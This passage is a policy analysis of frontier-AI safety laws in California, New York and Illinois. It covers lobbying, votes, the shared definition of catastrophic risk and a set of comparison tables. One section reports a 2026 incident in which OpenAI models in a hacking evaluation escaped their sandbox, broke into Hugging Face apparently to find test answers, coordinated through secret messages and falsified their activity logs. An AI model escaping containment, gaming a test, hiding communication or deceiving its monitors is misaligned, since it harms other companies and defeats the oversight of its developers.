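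### Positions on the final bill

Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter that the committee's staff reprinted, the company praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. It said the bill would formalize what it and other leading developers were already doing, and that without a law, they might do less under competitive pressure. The argument is reasonable, but it also suited Anthropic, which would have to change little while the law held its competitors to a similar standard.

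No other frontier developer appears on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for further amendments in a joint letter. They wanted at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, better protection for trade secrets, and clearer limits on a developer's responsibility for models that others had modified.

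The three associations also quoted the working group to argue against the bill. The group had indeed warned against thresholds based on company size, which seemed to weaken the case for the $500 million revenue test, but it had also said that a revenue test might be appropriate for sparing startups.

They also wrote, less convincingly, that the group had warned against the level of disclosure in SB 53, quoting a passage that advises care in revealing specific vulnerabilities. But SB 53 let developers redact sensitive details and kept the internal risk summaries confidential. The working group had written that companies could give the government sensitive commercial information at little risk if officials kept it secure.

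Other critics thought Wiener had conceded too much. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. In December, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments that reduced the number of people who qualified for protection. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

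Wiener defended the compromise in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, saying he had worked with the governor on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". Winning his signature was a serious consideration after one veto. The staff's explanation of the cuts is good evidence that industry objections shaped the final text, but it does not show which organization obtained which change, or how many Newsom's office would have insisted on anyway.

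### The first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and had its first major test that summer. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their isolated test environment to the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the answers to the hacking test.

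Mission Local reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some also falsified parts of their own activity logs. It was probably the clearest public case so far of AI systems escaping their developer's control and harming another company, and it was the kind of warning the working group wanted the state to receive.

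But OpenAI did not have to report the hack. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that it "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below the law's definition of a catastrophe. The law also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception substantially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to bring it out.

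That last provision may be relevant because OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, not deception, and the falsified logs look like an attempt to defeat monitoring. A prosecutor would still have to show that the deception had raised the risk of a catastrophe. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published their detailed outside investigation only after Snow had testified.

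The September amendments probably did not make the difference. Phillips-Robins and Singer's summary of the July version mentions a duty to report a loss of control that caused harm, but it is unclear whether a break-in would have counted as harm. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin, who had worked for one of that bill's sponsors, thought mandatory audits might have helped prevent the incident. Both had wanted Newsom to sign SB 1047, and nobody can check how developers would have behaved under it.

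The investigation shows what California lost by dropping the audits. METR and Redwood could examine the incident only with OpenAI's permission and on its conditions. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. A legally required auditor might have been able to refuse such terms.

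There is little official information about how well companies are complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general do not have to publish their first summaries of incident and whistleblower reports until January 1, 2027. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on whom the law should cover are due the same day.

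*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report with 13 authors, gives the fullest assessment so far. It describes SB 53 as a critical first step and notes that risks that had seemed hypothetical a year earlier had become "serious, documented concerns". It recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research.

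The Carnegie report is not an independent assessment of the working group's ideas, because Singer was again the lead writer and Cuéllar was a coauthor. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and another author now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The report's criticisms of SB 53 are perhaps more convincing because its writers had a strong incentive to defend the law.

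The hack changed some positions quickly. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* presents this as a reversal. OpenAI had fought SB 1047, but it was not among the registered opponents of SB 53. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused some internal work on Astra, a coming model, after finding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself.

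On September 18, Newsom issued an executive order that told agencies to study mandatory verification, shutdown powers and wider incident reporting, and to speed up implementation of two new laws on AI auditors. Those laws set standards for auditors but do not require any developer to hire one (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that on November 16 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the hack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security. A case about poor security could rest on older California laws, so the lawsuit alone does not prove that the state has enforced SB 53.

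Two days later the administration published its recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). It said the state should set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Most of these proposals would need new legislation. They would restore the outside checks that Wiener had removed from SB 53, and the shutdown power would go further than SB 1047's "kill switch" because the state itself could order the shutdown.

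### Persuasion or political cover

The public record contains more evidence that the working group helped SB 53 pass by giving Newsom and Wiener a respectable basis for a compromise than by convincing skeptics that catastrophic risk deserved a law.

Newsom was already largely convinced of the danger when he vetoed SB 1047, writing in his veto message that California could not wait for a catastrophe. The requirements for companies changed more between the two bills than his view of the danger did. SB 53 had no shutdown requirement, no audits and much smaller penalties, and Newsom might have signed such a bill even without the working group's report.

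Newsom also signed SB 53 after Wiener had removed much of the verification, which the working group considered essential. If the group's reasoning had persuaded him, he would probably have fought to keep it, though he may have done so in private. He did ask for mandatory outside checks a year later, after the Hugging Face hack.

Wiener cited the working group's report as the basis for his bill, Anthropic cited it in support, and the trade associations cited it in opposition. Newsom seems to have borrowed from it too. The group had written that California could provide a blueprint for "well-balanced policies beyond its borders". In his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented the law as a blueprint and referred to "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders".

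The votes on SB 53 do little to show which of the two explanations is right. The Senate voted 37 to 0 for the bill before Wiener added the transparency requirements, so most of those senators were voting on whistleblower protections and CalCompute.

The group probably changed what counted as a good argument in Sacramento. Li had opposed SB 1047, but she put her name to a report that treated biological weapons and loss of control as reasons to act early. The committee's staff quoted the report throughout their analysis of SB 53, including its point that oversight should cover models a company has not yet released. A legislator who doubted the extinction warnings of 2024 could support the new bill as a way to learn more about the risks.

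## How New York and Illinois passed their laws

New York's legislature passed a frontier-model bill in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53, but the law New York finally adopted follows California's text closely. Illinois used the same text in 2026 and added independent audits, which Senator Wiener had cut from SB 53 the year before. The sponsors in both states spoke about weapons and cyberattacks far more than about human extinction.

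### The RAISE Act in the legislature

Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Democrat, introduced the RAISE Act on March 5, 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025). Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a Senate version on March 27. Bores, who has a master's degree in computer science, said he had narrowed and simplified the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations*.

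New York's bill required developers to have a safety plan for preventing critical harm. According to States Newsroom's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), a disaster counted as critical harm if it killed or seriously injured more than 100 people, or did $1 billion or more in damage, and resulted from weapons or from crimes an AI system committed. The bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training. Lawmakers dropped independent audits and whistleblower protections before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*.

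In May, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chaired the Senate's technology committee, promoted the RAISE Act together with bills on algorithmic discrimination, worker displacement and chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. Pluribus News reports that labor unions, privacy advocates and groups concerned with young people's online safety supported this wider effort. Some of them may have cared little about engineered pandemics, but the package meant that supporters of the older AI agenda and of the RAISE Act were asking for votes together. At the time, Republicans in Congress were trying to block state AI laws for ten years.

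A coalition of industry groups and opponents of technology regulation wrote that it shared the sponsors' goal but that the bill would put "unworkable burdens" on developers. Bores replied that large AI companies had already promised the Biden administration that they would do much of what the bill required. The exchange closely resembled the one in California, where most business groups had also criticized the requirements without denying the danger.

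The Senate voted on June 12, the last scheduled day of the session. The official transcript, New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), shows no debate. Only Gounardes spoke on the bill, and he did so after the clerk had called the roll. The bill passed 58 to 1. Senator Jeremy Cooney voted against it and gave no reason.

The Senate's 58 to 1 vote for the RAISE Act is weak evidence that the catastrophic-risk argument had convinced senators. The Senate passed a long list of bills in the same way that day, including a property-tax exemption in Nassau County that it approved 58 to 1 just before the RAISE Act. The vote shows that almost no senator objected strongly enough to oppose a colleague's bill. The Assembly vote was 119 to 22, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*, so there was at least some resistance there.

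### What Gounardes told the Senate and the public

Gounardes told senators that he was talking about the most expensive models, not chatbots or people getting answers from ChatGPT. He said even the makers of these models did not fully understand them. He cited leading scientists and company executives who thought the technology could cause "incredible harm and destruction", and he mentioned a recent newspaper article by Anthropic's chief executive. He said companies needed safety plans and a "pull-the-plug" plan for emergencies.

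The contrast with chatbots was misleading, since products such as ChatGPT run on frontier models. Gounardes also overstated AI's abilities when he told the Senate that it was already "fully capable" of creating chemical and biological weapons. He was more careful in his press release that day, which quoted OpenAI's assessment that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was close to being able to help novices. That is a serious warning, but it concerns help with only part of the work of making a weapon.

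Gounardes (2025) opened the press release *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* by asking whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags, and then why they would let the child use powerful AI without safeguards. This presented the RAISE Act as ordinary product safety, although the bill dealt with disasters that would kill or injure more than 100 people, not the everyday risks of a child using a chatbot. The background section further down referred more bluntly to "catastrophic risks to humanity" and quoted the International AI Safety Report on society losing control of general-purpose AI.

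### Bargaining with Governor Hochul

Under New York's rules, when a bill passes the Senate before the Assembly, its sponsor can ask the Senate to delay sending it to the governor. Open States' *S 6953* (2025) shows that the RAISE Act did not reach Governor Kathy Hochul until December 9, almost six months after it passed.

Both sides used the time to lobby her. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked her in June to veto the bill, arguing that it would harm innovation without making the public safer. In August, Gounardes and Bores pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI, and argued that these developers could therefore comply with the RAISE Act (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*).

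When Newsom signed SB 53 in September, the two sponsors said in another statement (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, 2025) that the California law proved safeguards were possible and that their own bill did the same "simple, crucial thing". The comparison made the RAISE Act look less radical but probably also made it harder for them to object when Hochul offered California's law in place of their own.

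Hochul made that offer at the start of the negotiations, and City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she treated it as her best offer. The sponsors refused to weaken the bill that much, and the talks seemed stuck for a time. Hochul wrote in her approval message that the bill imposed broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025).

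It is less clear who gave Hochul the idea of aligning the bill with California's SB 53. Berman and Oberfield, two lawyers, write that pressure from technology companies led her to soften the bill. Gounardes accused "tech and venture capital" of trying to write their own safety laws, and Bores said some in industry had argued that states should go no further than SB 53. On the day Hochul signed, the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment because it would reduce the patchwork of state rules. These accounts show that Hochul proposed the alignment and that industry wanted it, but not which company or association, if any, asked her for it.

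The table compares the bill that the legislature passed with the version the two sides agreed on.

| Subject | As passed in June 2025 | As agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which large companies it covers | Those that spend over $100 million on computing for training | Those with enough annual revenue |
| Models the developer finds unsafe | No release | No ban on release |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
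| What triggers a report | Includes a belief that a threat is imminent | A reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office |

Hochul's first proposal had copied California's 15-day deadline and would have required a report only once an incident had definitely happened. The sponsors won back the shorter deadline and the "reasonable belief" standard. They also changed some of California's wording, so that developers must describe in "detail" how they "handle" risks rather than how they "approach" them. Fees from developers will fund the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

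Gounardes said New York now had "the strongest law in the country", but Berman and Oberfield thought it went no further in substance than SB 53. The sponsors got a faster reporting deadline than California's and an office with wider powers. But they lost the ban on releasing unsafe models, the only provision that would have directly stopped a company from doing something dangerous. The revenue test also leaves out foreign developers and startups that spend heavily on training but earn little, a gap that California's working group had warned about.

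Hochul's rewrite broadened the law in one respect. The legislature's definition of critical harm covered only weapons and crimes, but the rewrite adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which also covers loss of control. The addition was apparently a by-product of copying California's language.

Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, eight days after President Trump had warned states against regulating AI. Gounardes introduced the chapter amendments on January 8, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Hochul signed them in March.

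### Three competing bills in Illinois

Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed her first frontier-model bill on February 3, 2026. The official summary, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), describes a published safety framework, incident reports, civil penalties and a public computing cluster called ILCompute. SB 53 has close counterparts to all four, and its cluster has a similar name. The summary does not mention audits.

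By April, OpenAI and Anthropic were supporting different bills. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have been protected if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). The protection would also have covered cases in which a model had helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon.

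These thresholds are almost the same as those in the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed. Bores and Gounardes used them to define the disasters a company must try to prevent, while SB 3444 would have exempted companies from paying for disasters of that scale. Legislators can accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and still write a law that favors developers.

Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261. SB 3261 would have required public plans for safety and child protection, and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. OpenAI told reporters that SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

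The legal experts Munis interviewed thought SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that companies engaged in very dangerous activities are usually liable regardless of their state of mind, so requiring intent or recklessness for liability set "the bar very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who had worked with New York lawmakers on bills to increase developers' liability, considered the approach "pretty indefensible".

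OpenAI was also preparing for the possibility that Congress would not act. In the same month, Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told an Illinois Senate committee that the company saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in "advancing aligned frameworks". She said these frameworks could set a national direction while Congress did nothing (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Two years earlier, OpenAI had told Senator Wiener that frontier models were a matter for the federal government.

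### Sixteen days in May

The bill that became law began in January 2025 as a shell, a nearly empty bill that legislators introduce early and fill in later. Senate President Don Harmon filed it, and it stalled that April. On May 11, 2026, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the whole text with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The House passed the finished bill 16 days later, according to the legislative history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

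- May 13: the Senate Executive Committee approves the new text, 13 to 0.
- May 20: the committee approves a second amendment by the same vote.
- May 21: the Senate adopts four amendments and passes the bill, 52 to 5.
- May 26: the House Executive Committee approves it, 12 to 0.
- May 27: the House passes it, 110 to 0.
- July 6: Governor JB Pritzker signs it.

All five senators who voted no were Republicans, but other Republicans supported the bill. Senator Sue Rezin became a chief co-sponsor the day before the Senate vote. The Republican leaders of both chambers, Tony McCombie in the House and John Curran in the Senate, added their names on the day the House voted. House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch briefly sponsored the bill before handing it to Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat.

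SB 315 contains neither the liability shield that OpenAI had supported in April nor the right to sue over harm to children that Anthropic had favored. Late amendments made clear that the bill created no new civil liability, which largely left the liability question that had divided the two companies to existing law. Both companies then testified in favor of the bill.

According to the law firm Akerman, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company was now trying to get a series of similar state laws passed. Illinois lawmakers also liked the idea. They estimated that the three states had about 20 percent of the country's population but 40 percent of its AI market, so matching laws there could work much like a national standard.

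Pritzker promised to sign the bill soon after it passed, without bargaining as Hochul had. At the signing, he blamed "special interests" for the lack of a federal law.

### How the audits survived

From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have proven competence in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the company. The company must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Dougherty writes that New York requires a single audit, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Morrison Foerster found that only Illinois requires independent audits.

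The trade groups opposed the Illinois bill's audit provisions most strongly. TechNet complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted Illinois to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had done. On the morning of the House vote, the Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, asked lawmakers to reject the bill, but no House member voted against it.

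Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, objected to the cost for firms with few or no lawyers. That was a weak argument against the audits, which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His better argument was that smaller companies might count as frontier developers if they adapted someone else's large model. Even then, they would face only the lighter duties.

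Kudon also complained that the audits broke an understanding that all three states would follow the same framework (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Industry had used California's law to weaken New York's bill, and now some of its representatives were using both laws to argue against a stronger one in Illinois.

The audit requirement probably survived partly because most of the objections were practical, and lawmakers could answer them without dropping it. On May 13 Curran complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. Amendments a week later set out who could do an audit, what it had to cover and how to protect confidential information, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. According to Schweikert, these changes came from requests and recommendations by the state emergency agency, Anthropic, Senate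 Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that wanted stronger regulation. Curran became a co-sponsor two weeks after his complaint.

The support of OpenAI and Anthropic presumably also helped, because the trade groups could not say that every frontier developer found the audits unworkable. Anthropic had been the only frontier developer to publicly support California's SB 53.

The audits are also narrow. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, explained at the signing that an auditor checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. A company with a poor framework could pass its audit and still release a risky model. Wisor wanted outside evaluators to judge the models themselves and whether they were ready for release. That would have demanded much more of developers, who might have fought it harder.

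It is uncertain whether there will be enough qualified auditors by 2028. Didech pointed to large accounting firms entering the field, but Akerman notes that AI safety auditors have no widely recognized standards or licenses.

### What the sponsors warned about

Illinois sponsors said less than Gounardes had about harm to humanity and more about recent events. At the signing, Didech said the harms were not theoretical. He mentioned a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired, an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility, and Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public. The first two examples probably fall outside the law, which sets the same minimum scale of harm as SB 53.

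Edly-Allen compared AI to the "wild, wild West" and said lawmakers could not repeat their approach to social media, the Daily Herald reported. In a statement published by the Illinois Senate Democrats, she said the law would put safeguards in place before "a preventable catastrophe". At the signing she joked that if someone taught AI to fish, it might empty the river trying to work out how. The joke describes a system pursuing a goal too far, which is close to what researchers call loss of control, though she did not use the term.

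Wisor gave the clearest warning about weapons. He testified that three leading companies had reported, in their own safety evaluations, that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

| Danger | New York's sponsors | Illinois's sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Not by name, but "catastrophic risks to humanity" | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Named in the press release and the bill's stated purpose | Hinted at in a joke |
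| Weapons | Chemical and biological weapons, on the Senate floor | Mostly left to a supporting witness |
| Cyberattacks | Named in the bill's stated purpose | Mythos and the attack on a water utility |
| Consumer protection | Seatbelts, airbags and a child using AI | Social media as a warning |

Sponsors in both states used everyday comparisons to make an unfamiliar danger seem like an ordinary subject for regulation. Didech drew comparisons with cars, electricity and air travel. This may be why legislators who doubted the more extreme warnings could still vote yes. What the sponsors said is not enough evidence to confirm this, because politicians choose their words for the public and few members of either legislature explained their votes.

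### Copying, advocates or alarm

Copying explains the final wording of both laws well. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found the definitions of catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois virtually identical, down to the exceptions. Hochul proposed nearly all of the text of California's SB 53, and Edly-Allen's February bill even included its provision for a computing cluster. Illinois's law also seems to draw on New York's, since it has the same 72-hour deadline and scale of penalties.

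But copying a settled text cannot explain why New York's legislature acted. It passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, five days before California's expert group published its final report and almost a month before Wiener added transparency requirements to SB 53. The only prominent model then was SB 1047, which had been defeated. Bores took it up, so he must have had some reason for wanting a bill other than the convenience of copying a tested law.

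Shared advocates are a good explanation for the laws' similarity. OpenAI openly pursued matching state laws, Anthropic supported the bills in both California and Illinois, and Tech:NYC praised the alignment in New York. The companies mostly influenced the form of the laws, though. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and promoted the common framework in Illinois only after two states had enacted it. Secure AI, a safety advocacy group, also helped shape the Illinois bill, but the accounts of New York's bargaining mention only the governor, legislators and industry.

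Alarm in 2026 about what AI models could do came too late to have started either state's effort. New York's law was already signed, and in Illinois, Edly-Allen had filed her first bill two months before Anthropic restricted Mythos in April. Alarm may still have affected how quickly and how strongly Illinois acted. Her proposal included audits only after the Mythos announcement, and Didech cited the model as proof that the danger was real. The announcement may have prompted the audits, but Secure AI's involvement could also explain them.

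None of the three explains why Illinois passed a law when other states did not. Legislators in Massachusetts and Michigan could copy the same text and had heard the same news about Mythos, yet their bills had not become law by July, when Brennen reviewed the year's legislation. Illinois also had a shell bill ready to use, legislative leaders of both parties who put their names to it, and a governor who wanted to sign. These advantages probably determined whether the catastrophic-risk argument led to a law that year, though they had little to do with how strong the argument was.

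## The wording of the laws compared

California, New York and Illinois now define catastrophic risk in the same words. Their definition includes a model escaping human control, which SB 1047 did not name. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster, but none of the three laws does this.

### The shared definition

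The definition became law in SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an online archive of AI laws, shows that it has two parts. The first is about scale. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident, to which a developer's frontier model materially contributes, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The second part is about how the harm happens. In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

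- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A risk has to satisfy both parts. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, combines them as if any one item were enough.

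The definition appears almost word for word in New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and in Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). New York's lawmakers even kept California's remark that AI could help with "wildfire forecasting and prevention".

The table compares the shared definition with the two earlier ones, from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as first passed.

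| Subject | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing; some fine-tuned versions | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing; some smaller models trained from these | Over 10^26 operations, including later training |
| Companies | All developers of such models; operators of large computing clusters | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | All developers of such models, but most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
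| Deaths and injuries | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured in one incident |
| Damage | At least $500 million, except for weapons | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion in one incident |
| Weapons | Creation or use | Creation or use | Expert-level help with creation or release |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by a model or with its precise instructions | Only as a crime by a model acting alone | Only by a model acting alone |
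| Other crimes by a model | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Same as SB 1047 | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Loss of control | Not named | Something to test for | A named route to catastrophe |
| Anything else | Harms of comparable severity | Nothing | Nothing |

The newer definition is wider in some places and narrower in others. Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act roughly halved the number of casualties needed, though it weakened much else in the bill. But all three laws' definition excludes a cyberattack that a gang carries out using a model's step-by-step advice, however much damage it does, because the laws count advice only when it concerns weapons. SB 1047 would have covered "precise instructions" for attacking critical infrastructure. The shorter list of crimes also leaves out arson, unless the model had also evaded someone's control.

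The newer laws dropped SB 1047's requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train. As computing gets cheaper, a training run of 10^26 operations may cost less than that, and SB 1047 would then have stopped covering it. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of the developers who newly cross that threshold may still be exempt from the main duties because of the revenue test.

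New York also dropped a provision on distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing. This provision partly addressed Newsom's objection that small models can be dangerous too, and no enacted law has an equivalent.

### A model that evades control

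SB 1047 did not name loss of control as a harm and dealt with it only through duties such as the shutdown requirement. SB 53 added loss of control to its definition of catastrophic risk and left out the shutdown requirement.

The first RAISE Act already had nearly the same phrase in its requirements for safety protocols. A developer had to describe how it tested whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user" in a way that made critical harm more likely. New York's law did not treat evading control as a separate way for a model to cause catastrophe until the state adopted California's definition.

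None of the texts defines "evading" or "control". The words "or user" could matter a great deal, since a model might ignore the person using it while its developer could still switch it off. An incident under this clause must also meet the scale test, so a model that escapes and does little damage has not caused a catastrophe in the legal sense.

Two less prominent provisions probably affect developers more. All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that causes death or even a single bodily injury. Large developers must also describe how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use.

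The stated reasons for worrying about loss of control became shorter as the text moved from state to state. SB 53's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". The New York version of that sentence ends at "catastrophic risks", and the Illinois act has no findings. In terms of the five degrees of uptake, loss of control is part of the definition and creates duties in all three states, but only California's law gives it as a reason. Legislators in New York and Illinois could have picked up the loss-of-control clause by copying the rest of the text, so its presence is weak evidence that they thought much about the risk.

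### What the definition leaves out

All three laws exclude risks from information that the public could already get "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model. The exclusion applies if a chatbot repeats a textbook passage about a toxin, but probably not if it combines scattered findings from dozens of papers into a working recipe, because no public source contains the recipe. A company also cannot defend itself by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. SB 1047's exclusion was looser because it ruled out only other *covered* models as sources, so the output of a smaller model might have counted as public.

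The laws also exclude the lawful activity of the federal government, such as military use of a model. A third exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. For example, if a gang used a chatbot only to correct the grammar in its emails, enormous damage done by the gang's separate hacking program would not count as harm from the chatbot.

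A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. An attack that caused $700 million in repair costs and reduced the victim's market value by $2 billion would therefore stay below the threshold.

The first RAISE Act instead protected developers through a strict test of causation. If a person used a model to do harm, the test required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor, that the person's conduct be a foreseeable and "probable consequence" of them, and that better design or safeguards could have prevented it. A developer could have argued that no particular terrorist attack was a *probable* consequence of releasing a chatbot. The final law dropped this language, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, and the shared definition requires only a material contribution.

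### Two test cases

If a model attacked an electric grid by itself and caused $600 million in property damage but no deaths or injuries, SB 1047 would have covered the attack because the damage is above $500 million. The other texts would not treat it as a catastrophe because their threshold is $1 billion.

The first RAISE Act would probably still have required a report, because it covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm. The newer laws would require one only in special cases, for example if the model had also deceived its developer to get around monitoring. One could argue that a $600 million loss means a larger risk has partly materialized. But California's Office of Emergency Services did not think OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face hack, which suggests that officials would reject the argument.

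The attack would still be relevant to the developer's safety framework, because catastrophic risk depends on what a model could foreseeably do. A company whose model had just caused $600 million in damage would struggle to argue that $1 billion in damage was unforeseeable.

Suppose a model gives someone expert help with a nerve agent, which then kills 60 people and seriously injures nobody else. The three enacted laws cover this because more than 50 people died. The first RAISE Act would have covered it only if at least 40 more people had been seriously injured. Under SB 1047, 60 deaths would probably have counted as "mass casualties", but a court might have had to decide.

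| Text | Grid attack, $600 million, nobody hurt | Nerve agent, 60 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Covered | Probably covered |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Not covered, but probably reportable | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Covered |
| RAISE Act as amended | Not covered | Covered |
| SB 315 | Not covered | Covered |

If 60 patients died because hospitals relied on a model's wrong advice about doses, the enacted laws would not count the deaths as a catastrophe, since bad medical advice is not one of the three routes. Three separate nerve-agent attacks that killed 20 people each would not count either, because the casualties have to come from a single incident.

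### What developers have to do

The definitions determine which dangers the laws cover. The next table lists the resulting duties and the penalties for violating them.

| Subject | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test the model and add safeguards | Publish a safety protocol, record tests, add safeguards | Publish a report on the model | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
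| Release at unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as amended RAISE Act |
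| Registration with the state | None | None | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Other remedies for the attorney general | Damages and court orders | Court orders | None | None | None |

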